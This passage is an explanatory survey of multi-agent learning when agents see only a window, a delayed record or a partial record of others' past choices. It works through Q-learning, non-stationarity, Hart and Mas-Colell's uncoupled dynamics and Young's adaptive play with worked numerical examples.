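# Learning from a Limited or Delayed View of Other Agents' Past Choices

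## How an agent's view of others is limited, and why that makes learning hard

Multi-agent learning is the study of several decision-makers, or agents, that learn at the same time in a shared setting. Agents may be people, firms, robots or computer programs. Each chooses actions, sees some of the consequences and adjusts its later choices. The field draws on game theory, which analyses choices whose payoff depends on what others choose, and on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and reward. Its characteristic difficulty is that the other agents change their behaviour as they learn. An agent knows the others mainly through their past choices, and it seldom has the full record. It may have only the most recent choices, receive the record late or find some choices missing.

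### The basic vocabulary

Matching pennies is a simple game that can illustrate most of the terms. Two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. If the sides match, the matcher wins 1 and the mismatcher loses 1; if they differ, the payoffs swap. In a repeated game, the same players play round after round, and the history is the list of everything they have done so far. A policy is a rule that maps what a player has seen to an action, or to a probability for each action. For example, a policy could be to always show heads, or to show whatever the other player showed last.

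A best reply is the action or policy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If an opponent shows heads in 80% of rounds, regardless of what happened before, a matcher who always shows heads wins 80% of rounds, loses 20% and averages +0.6, which is the highest average possible. If the opponent tosses fairly, every policy averages 0, so every policy is a best reply. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies that are best replies to one another, so no player gains by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. If the players meet only once, the only Nash equilibrium in matching pennies is for both to toss fairly.

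A Nash equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses payoffs under which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 5. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

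Regret is how much more a player would have earned by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. Albrecht and colleagues give an example of ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player earned −21 in total. Against the same ten moves by the opponent, constant cooperation would have earned −30 and constant defection −15. The regret is therefore 6, or 0.6 a round. A learner has "no regret" if this average falls to zero or below as the number of rounds grows. The calculation holds the opponent's moves fixed, an important assumption discussed below.

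Q-learning is a method for finding good actions without knowing the rules of the game. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. This is its estimate of the long-run reward from taking a in s and acting well afterwards. After each step, which yields a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

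The maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count; both are between 0 and 1. The bracket is the difference between a fresh estimate, which includes the reward just received, and the old one. If we treat matching pennies as a game with one state and set γ to 0, only the current round counts. If a matcher's estimate for heads is 0.6, its learning rate is 0.1, and it shows heads and loses, the new estimate is 0.6 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.6) = 0.44.

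### Windows, delays and gaps

Suppose the matcher is about to choose its coin for round 101. With a complete view, it has the opponent's 100 earlier choices. With a window, it has only the most recent ones. The window length W is the number of recent rounds the agent can see or use, so with W = 10 the matcher has rounds 91 to 100. The limit may come from the agent's memory or be a deliberate choice. Tit-for-tat, a famous policy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so it uses W = 1 however long the available record is.

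A delay hides other agents' most recent choices. Its length d is the number of rounds that pass before an agent sees what another agent did. In the ordinary case d = 0, and an agent choosing for round 101 knows the result of round 100. With d = 3, the latest choice it knows is from round 97. If the agent also has a window of W rounds, then in round t it sees rounds t − d − W to t − d − 1. With W = 10 and d = 3, an agent choosing for round 101 sees rounds 88 to 97.

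Partial observation means that the agent sees only some of what happened, in old and new rounds alike. In matching pennies, an agent that wins when the coins match can work out the opponent's coin from its own coin and the result, so hiding the opponent's coin does not make observation partial. But suppose the agent learns only its combined score for each pair of rounds. If it shows heads, then tails, and scores 0, it won one round and lost the other. The opponent could have shown heads twice or tails twice. The agent cannot tell from this score whether the opponent always shows heads or always shows tails, and the best replies to those two are opposite.

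Such gaps are inherent in larger settings. Albrecht and colleagues mention robot soccer, where a player sees the field but must guess what actions its opponents chose, and markets, where traders see prices but not individual orders. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts learning algorithms by how much information they need. Some use only the agent's own rewards. Most also need the others' actions, and some need the others' payoffs or even the whole payoff table from the start.

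These limits would not matter very much if the other agents' behavior never changed. Against an opponent who plays heads at a fixed rate, a delay only makes the agent wait briefly at the beginning, and a short window only wastes data.

### The moving target

The others usually do change, and the effect on a single agent has an exact form. Write π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that the agents other than i, taken together, choose the actions a₋ᵢ in state s. Rewards and next states depend on everybody's actions, but agent i controls only its own. What it faces is therefore an average over what the others do:

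rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Both sums run over all possible a₋ᵢ. Rᵢ is the game's payoff rule for agent i, and T gives the probability of each next state s′. The environment is stationary for agent i if rᵢ and Tᵢ stay the same over time, and non-stationary otherwise. Rᵢ and T never change here, but rᵢ and Tᵢ are averages weighted by the others' policies, so they change when those policies change. For the matcher, if the opponent shows heads with probability p, heads is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 and tails is worth 1 − 2p.

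Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, make the same point about an agent's total return, which can change because the others have updated their policies, even if the game and the agent's own policy stay the same. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, claim that the effect is stronger the less agents know about each other's policies. They don't measure this, but matching pennies supports it, because a matcher who knew p before every round could calculate its best choice without having to learn p as it changes.

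In a stationary environment with one agent, Q-learning's estimates converge to the true optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. The sum of the rates must be infinite, so that the agent can always correct bad initial estimates, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that random variation eventually stops moving the estimates. A rate of 1/k at the kth trial of an action satisfies both requirements. The estimates converge because each update moves them, on average, towards values computed from r and T. Repeating that calculation leads to one fixed set of values, since each repetition reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, and the falling learning rate averages out the noise. This argument requires r and T to stay the same throughout. If the other agents are learning, each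 change in their policies produces a new set of optimal values, so the estimates no longer have a fixed set of values to converge to.

The learning-rate conditions even make the agent slow to adapt. With α = 1/k and γ = 0, the Q-value is the average of all rewards so far. Suppose a matcher has tried heads 1,000 times while its expected reward was +0.6, and the expected reward then drops to −0.4. The Q-value needs about 1,500 more trials of heads to fall to zero. With a constant rate of 0.1 it needs about nine, because each new trial cuts the weight of every old reward by a tenth. But a constant rate violates the condition on the squares, and the estimates never settle.

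Agents can still learn well without a proof that they will. Albrecht and colleagues ran two Q-learners that ignored each other on an 11-by-11 grid, where they had to collect two items, one of which needed both agents at once. The pair learned the best joint behaviour and solved the task sooner than a single central learner, because each agent had 6 actions to explore per state, while the central learner had 36 combinations. Theoretical results for two-player, two-action games are mixed. In an idealised 2010 analysis that the textbook summarises, Wunder, Littman and Babes assumed infinitesimally small learning steps. They predicted that independent Q-learners reach the equilibrium in games of the matching-pennies type, but may fluctuate chaotically in the Prisoner's Dilemma and receive higher rewards than they would at equilibrium.

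### Ten rounds or a hundred

A longer window makes an agent slower to detect a change in an opponent's play. Consider a matcher that estimates the value of heads by averaging what heads would have paid over the last W rounds. It sees the opponent's coin every round, so it can include rounds in which it played tails. The opponent has long shown heads at a rate of 0.8, and the rate then falls to 0.3, so the true value of betting on heads falls at once from +0.6 to −0.4. Five rounds later, a 10-round window holds five old rounds and five new ones, and its expected average is (5 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.4) / 10 = +0.1. A 100-round window holds 95 old rounds and five new ones, and its expected average is (95 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.4) / 100 = +0.55. Both averages still favour heads, which is now the losing bet, but the shorter window's average is much closer to turning negative.

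More generally, the expected average k rounds after the drop is 0.6 − k/W, for k up to W. It reaches zero after 0.6 × W rounds, which is 6 rounds for W = 10 and 60 for W = 100. The matcher loses 0.8 points for each round on the wrong coin, the difference between −0.4 and +0.4. Leaving chance aside, it loses about 5 points after the drop with the short window and 48 with the long one. A delay of d = 3 makes the matcher switch three rounds later with either window and lose another 2.4 points.

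A longer window still helps because it averages out chance. If the opponent shows heads half the time, the payoff in each round is +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the average of W independent rounds has a standard error of 1/√W. That is about 0.32 for ten rounds and 0.1 for a hundred. If the opponent instead shows heads 60% of the time, the expected payoff from playing heads is +0.2, but a 10-round window will still contain more tails than heads about 17% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a 100-round window. Shorter windows track changes in the opponent's play better but are noisier, so the best length depends on how often and how much that play changes, which the agent does not know in advance.

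Both errors turn up in experiments. The agent in *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play* (2011) estimates an opponent's strategy from past play and multiplies the weight of old observations by a factor λ each round. This acts as a gradual window of roughly 100 rounds when λ = 0.99 and roughly 20 when λ = 0.95. The method adjusts λ during play, but the starting value still mattered. When λ started at 0.99, the estimate failed to follow the opponent's first jump. In *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018), the agent uses its recent winning rate to infer the opponent's type. With a very short window, it made many adjustments before it could exploit the opponent. The number of adjustments fell quickly as the window grew, then levelled off. The suggested hypothesis is that luck sways a winning rate measured over few games, which leads the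 agent to misjudge the opponent's type.

### When the opponent is reacting

The opponent's rate in the example may have fallen because the matcher kept showing heads. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of mutual adaptation in rock-paper-scissors, where one agent comes to favour paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first adapts to the scissors, and so on. In that case, the window both measures the opponent and controls how fast the agent itself changes, and so what the opponent has to respond to.

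Even a complete record of past choices, seen without delay, can mislead a player whose opponent adapts. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) gives an example in which two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent begins by taking two. Whether the player then takes one stone or two, the opponent can force a win, so the player wins only if the opponent's next move is a mistake. The pile is reset after each game, but the opponent keeps what it has learned and errs less often at positions it has met before. A win by taking two stones is therefore evidence about the opponent as it was before that game, but the player next faces the opponent as it is afterwards. Lyu and Xu compare an opponent whose weakness lasts with one who repairs it straight after game n. The first n results have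 the same distribution against both, so the player cannot use them to tell the two opponents apart, however large n is.

Regret is also a misleading measure when the opponent reacts, because it assumes the opponent's moves would have stayed the same whatever the player did. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 0.6 a round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and get 0.6 a round. Yet each player's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because constant defection would have scored higher if the opponent had still cooperated every round. In fact, a player who always defected would have faced defection from the second round on. Players who do drive their ordinary regret to zero end up defecting and get 0.2 each.

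Liu and colleagues propose a different measure of regret, in which the opponents respond to the changed history. This measure is more sensible but much harder to keep small. If policies can use their memory without restriction, the regret grows linearly in the worst case. Earlier work assumed that a round's payoff depends only on the last W actions, but this is not enough to solve the problem, because an early deviation changes what the opponents see, which changes what they do and therefore what everyone sees later. For example, tit-for-tat depends only on the previous round (W = 1), but if one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by accident, they take turns defecting forever.

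### Ways of coping

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the responses to non-stationarity into five kinds, from simple to elaborate. An agent can ignore the problem, as plain Q-learning does; forget old observations, as an agent using a window does; prepare for a particular class of opponent; learn a model of the opponent and revise it after a change; or reason about an opponent who is reasoning about the agent. The survey also distinguishes opponents who change by a small, bounded amount each round from those who change abruptly, like the one whose rate fell from 0.8 to 0.3.

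For agents built on deep neural networks, Papoudakis and colleagues also describe remedies that widen the view during training. For example, a central evaluator can use every agent's observations and actions while they learn, and the agents then act without it. Modelling other agents from their history is also difficult. Lin and colleagues note that the others' policies were changing while the history accumulated, and that each agent's model of the other has to include the other's model of it. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to newer work on learning rules that run at several timescales and on adapting quickly when a teammate's policy suddenly changes.

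Each of the nine cases that follow involves one or two of these limits. Players who try to reach an equilibrium from the last two rounds have W = 2. In the formation of conventions, each player draws a random sample from recent play, which combines a window with partial observation. The sliding-window case applies Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, to the last W rounds and varies W, while rock-paper-scissors with delayed observations varies d. In the minority game, W is the length of the record of past outcomes that the whole crowd reacts to. The Q-learning sellers use only the previous round's prices, so W = 1. Cooperative teams have partial observation and also train on out-of-date stored data. Games in which information arrives late combine a delay with policies restricted to a finite window, and the experiments on language models vary W from 0 to 80 rounds.

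## Reaching an equilibrium from the last two rounds

Suppose several players play a game repeatedly. Each one sees exactly what everybody did, knows only its own payoffs and reacts only to the last W rounds. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, asked how large W must be for them to be certain of settling on a Nash equilibrium. If the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, two rounds are enough, but in general one round is not.

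### What the players may know

Hart and Mas-Colell require each player's rule to be uncoupled and stationary. An uncoupled rule can depend on the player's own payoffs but not on anyone else's. A stationary rule gives the same action probabilities after the same last W rounds, whatever the round number. Without stationarity, players could use the opening rounds to signal their payoffs to one another through their moves, so uncoupledness would restrict them very little.

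The players are looking for a pure Nash equilibrium, in which each uses a single action with certainty, such as mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Matching pennies has only a mixed equilibrium, where the players randomise. A set of rules succeeds if, in every game that has a pure equilibrium and from every starting point, play reaches such an equilibrium with probability 1 and then stays there. This is a strict form of last-iterate convergence.

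The players could choose at random until they hit an equilibrium, but they would have trouble knowing when to stop. Each player can check whether its own action was a best reply, but not whether the others' actions were, because it does not know their payoffs.

### Why one round is not enough

The proof uses a two-player game in which each player has three actions. Each cell lists the players who earn a point, and any player not listed gets 0.

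| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **α** | row | column | row |
| **β** | column | row | row |
| **γ** | column | column | both |

If both players play only α and β, the game is matching pennies, with the row player as the matcher. If only one of them plays γ, the other gets the point. If both play γ, both get a point, and (γ, γ) is the only pure equilibrium. In each of the nine cells, at least one player is playing a best reply.

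With W = 1, a player who is best-replying must repeat its action. In the cell (α, γ), for example, the row player gets 1 and cannot do better. A second game can keep the row player's payoffs but give the column player 2 at (α, γ) and at (γ, α). There (α, γ) is the only pure equilibrium, so successful rules must keep play there once it arrives. The row player must then repeat α with certainty, because with W = 1 it faces the same decision every round, and any positive chance of moving away would eventually make it do so. An uncoupled rule can use only the player's own payoffs and the last round, which are the same in both games, so the row player must repeat α in the original game too. A suitable change to the other player's payoffs gives the same conclusion for every other cell.

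This makes (γ, γ) unreachable from any other action profile. If neither player plays γ, exactly one of them is not best-replying, and only that player can move, so the next round contains at most one γ. If exactly one player plays γ, the other is best-replying and must keep its action.

### When one round does suffice

The example depends on ties. Against γ, all three of a player's actions give the same payoff, so a player on α has no reason to switch. In two-player games where every best reply is unique, W = 1 is enough. Each player repeats its action if it was a best reply to the other's last action, and otherwise draws one of its actions at random. Suppose play is not at an equilibrium and the column player is not best-replying. It may then draw its equilibrium action while the row player repeats its own. If the row player is not yet on its equilibrium action, it is not best-replying either,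 since the best reply is unique, and it may draw the right action in the next round. Every starting point therefore has a positive chance of reaching equilibrium within two rounds, so with unlimited rounds play will eventually reach one.

This fails again with three players. In Hart and Mas-Colell's second example, each player tries to mismatch the player before it when playing α or β, and the only pure equilibrium is for all three to play γ, which gives each of them 6. If play starts at (α, β, α), only the first player is not best-replying. It can switch actions, even to γ, but the others will not join it there because at least two players are always best-replying, so no round ever contains more than one γ.

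Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014), in *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics*, completed the picture by finding the smallest sufficient W for every size of game:

| Players | Any payoffs | Unique best replies |
|---|---|---|
| Two, at least one with only two actions | 1 | 1 |
| Two, both with three or more actions | 2 | 1 |
| Three, at least one with only two actions | 2 | 1 |
| Three, all with three or more actions | 2 | 2 |
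| Four or more | 2 | 2 |

### The two-round rule

With W = 2, every player follows the same rule. If no player changed actions between the last two rounds, and a player's own action is a best reply to the others', that player repeats it. Otherwise, the player picks one of their actions uniformly at random.

To prove that this works, Hart and Mas-Colell sort the possible contents of the window into four classes:

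- The last two rounds were identical and at an equilibrium. Everybody is best-replying, so everybody repeats, and play stays there forever.
- The last two rounds differed, and the latest was at an equilibrium. Everybody randomises, and there is some chance that they all happen to repeat the latest round. That puts the same equilibrium in the window twice.
- The last two rounds differed, and the latest was not at an equilibrium. Everybody randomises, and there is some chance that they hit an equilibrium.
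- The last two rounds were identical but not at an equilibrium. At least one player is not best-replying, so it randomises, and there is some chance that it breaks the repetition.

So from any starting point, the players have a positive chance of settling permanently on an equilibrium within three rounds. The number of possible windows is finite, so this chance is at least some fixed q > 0. The probability that they have not settled after 3n rounds is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

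Seeing a second round helps because all players can tell at the same time when a round repeats the previous one. If players see only the last round (W = 1), a best-replying player can never risk moving, because that round might be an equilibrium that has to be preserved. If they see the last two (W = 2), a best-replying player has to stay put only after a repetition and is otherwise free to search. After a repetition, each player checks whether its own action is a best reply, and play stays the same if every player's action is, without anyone ever learning that it is at an equilibrium.

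Hart and Mas-Colell credit Aniol Llorente with showing that one player needs only W = 1 if all the others have W = 2. Jaggard and colleagues found a deterministic rule with W = 3 that works for all games, and another with W = 2 that works if every player has at least four actions. With W = 1, deterministic rules fail for every size of game.

### What the search costs

The theorem guarantees that the players eventually settle on an equilibrium, but not how soon. To calculate the average wait T from the rule, let m be the number of action combinations, and suppose that only one of them is a pure equilibrium. If everybody randomises, each combination comes up with probability 1/m, so the players need m rounds on average to play the equilibrium once. They then have a 1/m chance of playing it again in the next round, and if they miss, they start over. Therefore T = m + 1 + (1 − 1/m)T, which gives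 T = m² + m.

Two players with three actions each have m = 9 and wait about 90 rounds. Ten players with two actions each have m = 1,024 and wait about 1.05 million rounds, or twelve days at one round a second. Each additional two-action player quadruples the wait, so twenty would wait about 35,000 years. Someone who knew all the payoffs and could recognise the equilibrium at first sight would need only m random rounds on average. The players need about m² because they have to find it twice in a row.

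The formula is slightly off, because the players do not all randomise after an accidental repetition away from equilibrium. The size of the error depends on the game. For the 3-by-3 game above, the four classes give an average of 103.5 rounds instead of the formula's 90.

Players also have to try every action during the search, including ones that look terrible. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that merely forbidding players to choose the currently worst action would rule out convergence to Nash equilibrium in general. So the two-round rule is better read as a proof of what is possible with so little information than as a description of how people or firms behave.

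### Mixed equilibria need a longer window

When the only equilibria are mixed, the players must play their actions with the right frequencies, and the window must be long enough to show those frequencies. In this case, Hart and Mas-Colell aim for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than some tolerance by switching. Each player checks whether the last 2K rounds consist of the same block of K rounds played twice, so W = 2K. If they do, and the player's action frequencies within the block are close enough to a best reply to the others' frequencies, the player continues the cycle. Otherwise it randomises.

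K has to grow as the tolerance shrinks, because a block of K rounds can only represent frequencies in steps of 1/K. If payoffs lie between −M and M, K = 2M × (total number of actions of all players) / tolerance is long enough. For two players with two actions each, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, this gives K = 80 and W = 160. A tolerance of 0.01 gives W = 1,600. These lengths work for every game of that size, though particular games can need far less.

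Players can match the equilibrium frequencies without playing the equilibrium. In matching pennies, they could get stuck in a two-round cycle of heads against heads, then tails against tails. Each plays heads half the time, so each one's frequencies are a best reply to the other's, yet the matcher wins every round. Hart and Mas-Colell fix this with W = 3K and a rule under which each player occasionally pauses its cycle by repeating its last action. These pauses shift the cycles relative to each other, so the players' actions become independent in the long run.

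With any finite window, the probabilities that players use in each round still cannot be made to converge to an approximate equilibrium in every game. Suppose that the window contains the same combination of actions W times in a row. In a game with only a mixed equilibrium, this will happen by chance now and then, and a player must keep randomising when it does. In another game, with the same payoffs for this player but different ones for the others, that combination is the only equilibrium, and the player must stick to its part in it. The player has the same payoffs and sees the same window in both games, so it must act the same way in both and cannot meet both requirements.

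Players with a finite memory can solve the problem if that memory doesn't always have to hold the most recent rounds. They search for a repeated block as before, then stop updating the record and play the frequencies stored in it forever. An agent with a fixed sliding window loses even good earlier conclusions unless its current behaviour keeps writing them back into the window.

### Players who see only their own payoffs

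All of this assumes that players see one another's actions. Game theorists call learning completely uncoupled when each player knows only its own available actions, past choices and the payoffs it received. For example, a commuter may know how long each trip took but not which roads the other drivers chose.

Babichenko (2012), *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that no completely uncoupled rules lead play to a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in almost all games that have one. This holds even if players remember the entire history, so a longer W does not help. An earlier discussion paper, Babichenko (2010), *Completely Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibria*, showed that with finite memory, no such rules can make even the share of rounds spent at a pure equilibrium approach 1 in almost all such games. A player who cannot see the others' actions can check whether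 it is best-replying only by trying other actions. Continuing to try them disturbs the equilibrium, but if players stop, play may settle outside equilibrium. Babichenko did construct completely uncoupled rules that reach an approximate equilibrium and stay there.

The other approach is to accept occasional departures from equilibrium. In *Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008), each player has a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and one of four moods. A content player repeats its benchmark action, except that with a small probability ε it experiments, and it adopts the new action only if the payoff rises. If its payoff changes when it did not experiment, another player must have changed its action. It then becomes hopeful after a rise or watchful after a fall, and waits a round to see if the change lasts. If a lower payoff persists, it becomes discontent and tries actions at random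 until it becomes content again.

Young proved that for small enough ε, the players are at a pure equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time, provided that the game has one and that every group of players can affect the payoff of somebody outside it. Away from equilibrium, one well-chosen experiment is enough to change the benchmarks, which has probability on the order of ε. At equilibrium, a single experiment does not raise a player's payoff, so changing the benchmarks takes at least two experiments close together, which has probability on the order of ε² or less. When ε is small, play therefore stays much longer at equilibria than elsewhere. This is compatible with Babichenko's result, because the share of time at equilibrium can be made as close to 1 as one likes by choosing ε in advance, but it does not converge to 1 when ε is fixed.

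### Seeing how well others are doing

Players can also learn from people in the same position as themselves. In Block, Fudenberg and Levine (2019), *Learning dynamics with social comparisons and limited memory*, two large populations play each other, and every agent faces the whole opposing population in each period. An agent sees the highest payoff that anyone in its own population earned, but not the action that earned it. It remembers only its last action and whether it is content. If its payoff is close to the highest, it is content and keeps its action. Otherwise it picks an action at random. For each action, a few committed agents always play it, so someone is always using a best reply and earning the highest payoff.

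With W = 1 and this one extra number, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium in generic games (those without coincidental ties) if agents rarely make mistakes. Pure equilibria are more stable than mixed ones because the number of simultaneous mistakes needed to upset a pure equilibrium typically grows in proportion to the population, while a single mistake can start to move play away from a mixed one.

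Block and colleagues then let agents see the successful actions as well, and discontent agents choose only among the best replies they remember and their own last action. With a memory of one period, this extra information can make the outcome worse, because agents chase the last period's best reply and play can cycle forever without coming near an equilibrium. A longer memory removes the cycles. If the two sides have three actions each, remembering the best replies of the last nine periods is always enough. Discontent agents who see only payoffs may try any action, whereas those who see what worked last time try almost nothing else, and a longer memory restores some variety.

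### One round is enough in most large games

Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result for W = 1 shows that there are games in which every such rule fails, but not how many. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) counted these games in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, which first circulated in 2023. A game is connected if it has a pure equilibrium and, from every combination of actions that is not an equilibrium, players can reach every pure equilibrium by switching to best replies one at a time. A simple W = 1 rule succeeds in connected games. In every round, each player switches to a best reply to the others' last actions with some fixed probability, and otherwise repeats their own last action. This randomness allows players to move one at a time.

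Among games with no ties and at least one pure equilibrium, the share that is not connected shrinks exponentially with the number of players, provided the number of actions is small by comparison. The traps that make W = 1 fail are rare because they require a loop of action combinations in which all but one player are best-replying. In a random ten-player game with two actions each, a given combination has this property with probability 10/1,024, or about 1%, and a loop requires several such combinations next to one another.

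Games with many actions needed a separate proof, which *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, January 2026) provides. With three players and a growing number of actions, about 1.3% of the games that have a pure equilibrium are not connected. With four players, the share is about 0.002%. As the number of players grows, it goes to zero regardless of the number of actions.

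Two-player games are the exception, because the share that is connected falls to zero as the number of actions grows, and switching to best replies usually ends in a cycle. But Hart and Mas-Colell's W = 1 rule still works in all of these games, because dissatisfied players draw from all their actions and so can leave a cycle that best replies alone would never leave.

How reassuring this is depends on whether randomly drawn games resemble the ones people play. The count weights every possible ranking of outcomes equally, which makes some important classes of games vanishingly rare, including the potential games that economists use to model traffic congestion. (The W = 1 rule works in potential games anyway, because best replies never cycle in them.) The count also excludes games with ties, and ties are common in games with several stages. Because of the same connectivity, other learning rules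 also work in more games. One is adaptive play, in which players respond to samples of recent rounds. Johnston and colleagues still expect the W = 1 rule to take exponentially long to converge.

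## Conventions learned from random samples of recent play

Under the two-round rule, dissatisfied players pick actions at random until they reach an equilibrium. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) described players who instead always play a best reply, and the randomness comes from which past choices they happen to see.

In Young's model, adaptive play, a game has several roles, such as buyer and seller. Each round, new people from large populations fill those roles, and a record lists what everybody did in the last W rounds. Each newcomer sees only k of those W rounds, drawn at random and independently of the other newcomers' samples. The newcomer assumes that people in the other roles will play each action as often as they did in the sample, and plays a best reply to that expected play. Aurell and Karreskog (2020), in *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic*,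 compare this to buying a house. A bidder may never have bid before, but she knows how some earlier sales went and expects the other bidders to behave similarly.

A convention is a record in which all W rounds show the same strict equilibrium, meaning one where each player's best reply is unique. Any sample from this record contains only that equilibrium, so people keep playing their part in it and the record never changes.

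### Two players out of step

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. Let W = k = 1, and let the last round be (A, B), with the row player's action first. Each player chooses the best reply to the other's last action, so the row player plays B and the column player plays A. The new round is (B, A), which leads back to (A, B) in the same way. The players swap actions forever and never match, because both switch at the same time.

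Now let W = 2 and k = 1, and let the record contain (A, B) and then (B, A). Each player draws one of the two rounds. Since each opponent has played A once and B once, each player chooses A or B with equal probability, and they match with probability 1/2. If both play A, the record becomes (B, A), (A, A). The row player can only draw an A, so it plays A again. The column player can draw a B or an A, so it plays A with probability 1/2. If it does, both rounds in the record are (A, A) and the players have settled. The same reasoning applies if they first match on B, so their chance of settling within two rounds is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Including later chances, they take an average of 6.75 rounds to settle.

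A longer window does not solve the problem if the players see all of it. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, uses a game in which two people must decide who gives way. If exactly one yields, that person gets 1 and the other gets √2. Otherwise both get nothing. Yielding is the better choice if the opponent yielded in less than 1/(1 + √2), or about 41%, of the rounds seen. Suppose that in every recorded round either both yielded or both refused. With k = W, both players count the same number of yields, so they make the same choice as each other in every later round and never coordinate. A tie between yielding and refusing could let them choose differently, but no tie can occur because the threshold is irrational and the share of rounds is always rational.

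Hiding a single round is enough to break this deadlock. Take W = 10 and k = 9, and suppose that both players yielded in four of the ten rounds. A player whose sample omits one of those four rounds sees three yields in nine (33%) and yields, while a player whose sample omits one of the other six sees four in nine (44%) and refuses. The players therefore choose differently with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%. They are bound to reach four yields, because both yield when the count is below four and both refuse when it is above four, which moves the count towards four.

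Players who see the full history and reason alike switch at the same time, so they stay mismatched. With random samples, one player may respond to the latest round while the other draws older rounds and keeps its action, and the mismatch ends because only one of them changed. In the W = 1 rule for connected games, players got the same effect by repeating their last action with some fixed probability.

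### How much of the record to leave out

Young's theorem covers weakly acyclic games, in which every combination of actions can lead to a strict equilibrium through a sequence of best replies by one player at a time. The 3-by-3 game from the previous section is not weakly acyclic, because the best replies to α and β are always α or β, so play that starts with those actions never reaches (γ, γ). The games that Johnston and colleagues call connected are all weakly acyclic, so the theorem covers most large games that have a pure equilibrium and no ties.

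Let L be the number of single best replies needed to reach a strict equilibrium from the worst starting point. Melo and Lopes (2007), in *Convergence of independent adaptive learners*, restate Young's condition as

k ≤ W / (L + 2)

If it holds, and nobody makes mistakes, play reaches a convention with probability 1.

The number L + 2 comes from counting blocks of k rounds. By chance, all players may draw the same samples for k rounds in a row, and then each of them can repeat one action throughout, creating a block of k identical rounds. One player can now sample only that block and switch to a best reply, while the others keep drawing their old samples and repeat their actions. After another k rounds, they have created a new block, one step further along the path. The window must hold the original k rounds, the first identical block and up to L more blocks, which makes (L + 2)k rounds. Once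 the path reaches an equilibrium, all players can sample that block and repeat its actions until they fill the record. This sequence is very unlikely in any given stretch of play, but its probability never falls below some fixed positive number, so it happens eventually.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A two-by-two coordination game, in which both matching outcomes are strict equilibria, has L = 1, so Young's bound requires k ≤ W/3. The example with W = 2 and k = 1 breaks this bound and still settles. Much later work has assumed that players sample at most half of the record. Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024), in *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games*, proved that any incomplete sample is enough in two-by-two coordination games. With W = 10, Young's bound allows samples of up to three rounds and the half-record limit allows up to five,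 but samples of nine also work.

*Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) examines a related model, in which agents observe the actions of randomly chosen opponents. Behaviour converges to one of the pure coordinated equilibria if all agents have the same sample size, whether small or large, but miscoordination often persists if some rely on small samples and others on large ones.

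Melo and Lopes also adapted the rule to players who cannot see one another's actions. Each player samples k of its last W rounds, averages the payoff of each action in the sample and chooses the action with the highest average. It chooses actions missing from the sample only when it explores, which it does less and less often. Melo and Lopes prove convergence to a pure equilibrium in weakly acyclic games under the same bound on k. This is compatible with Babichenko's impossibility result, which concerns rules that must work in almost all games with a pure equilibrium, including games that are not weakly acyclic. Melo and Lopes also simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma 1,000 times for 900 rounds. Every run ended in mutual defection, which gave each player −5, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each 5. Melo and Ribeiro (2008), in *Emerging coordination in infinite team Markov games*, extended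 a variant called biased adaptive play to team games with infinitely many states.

### Occasional mistakes and the long run

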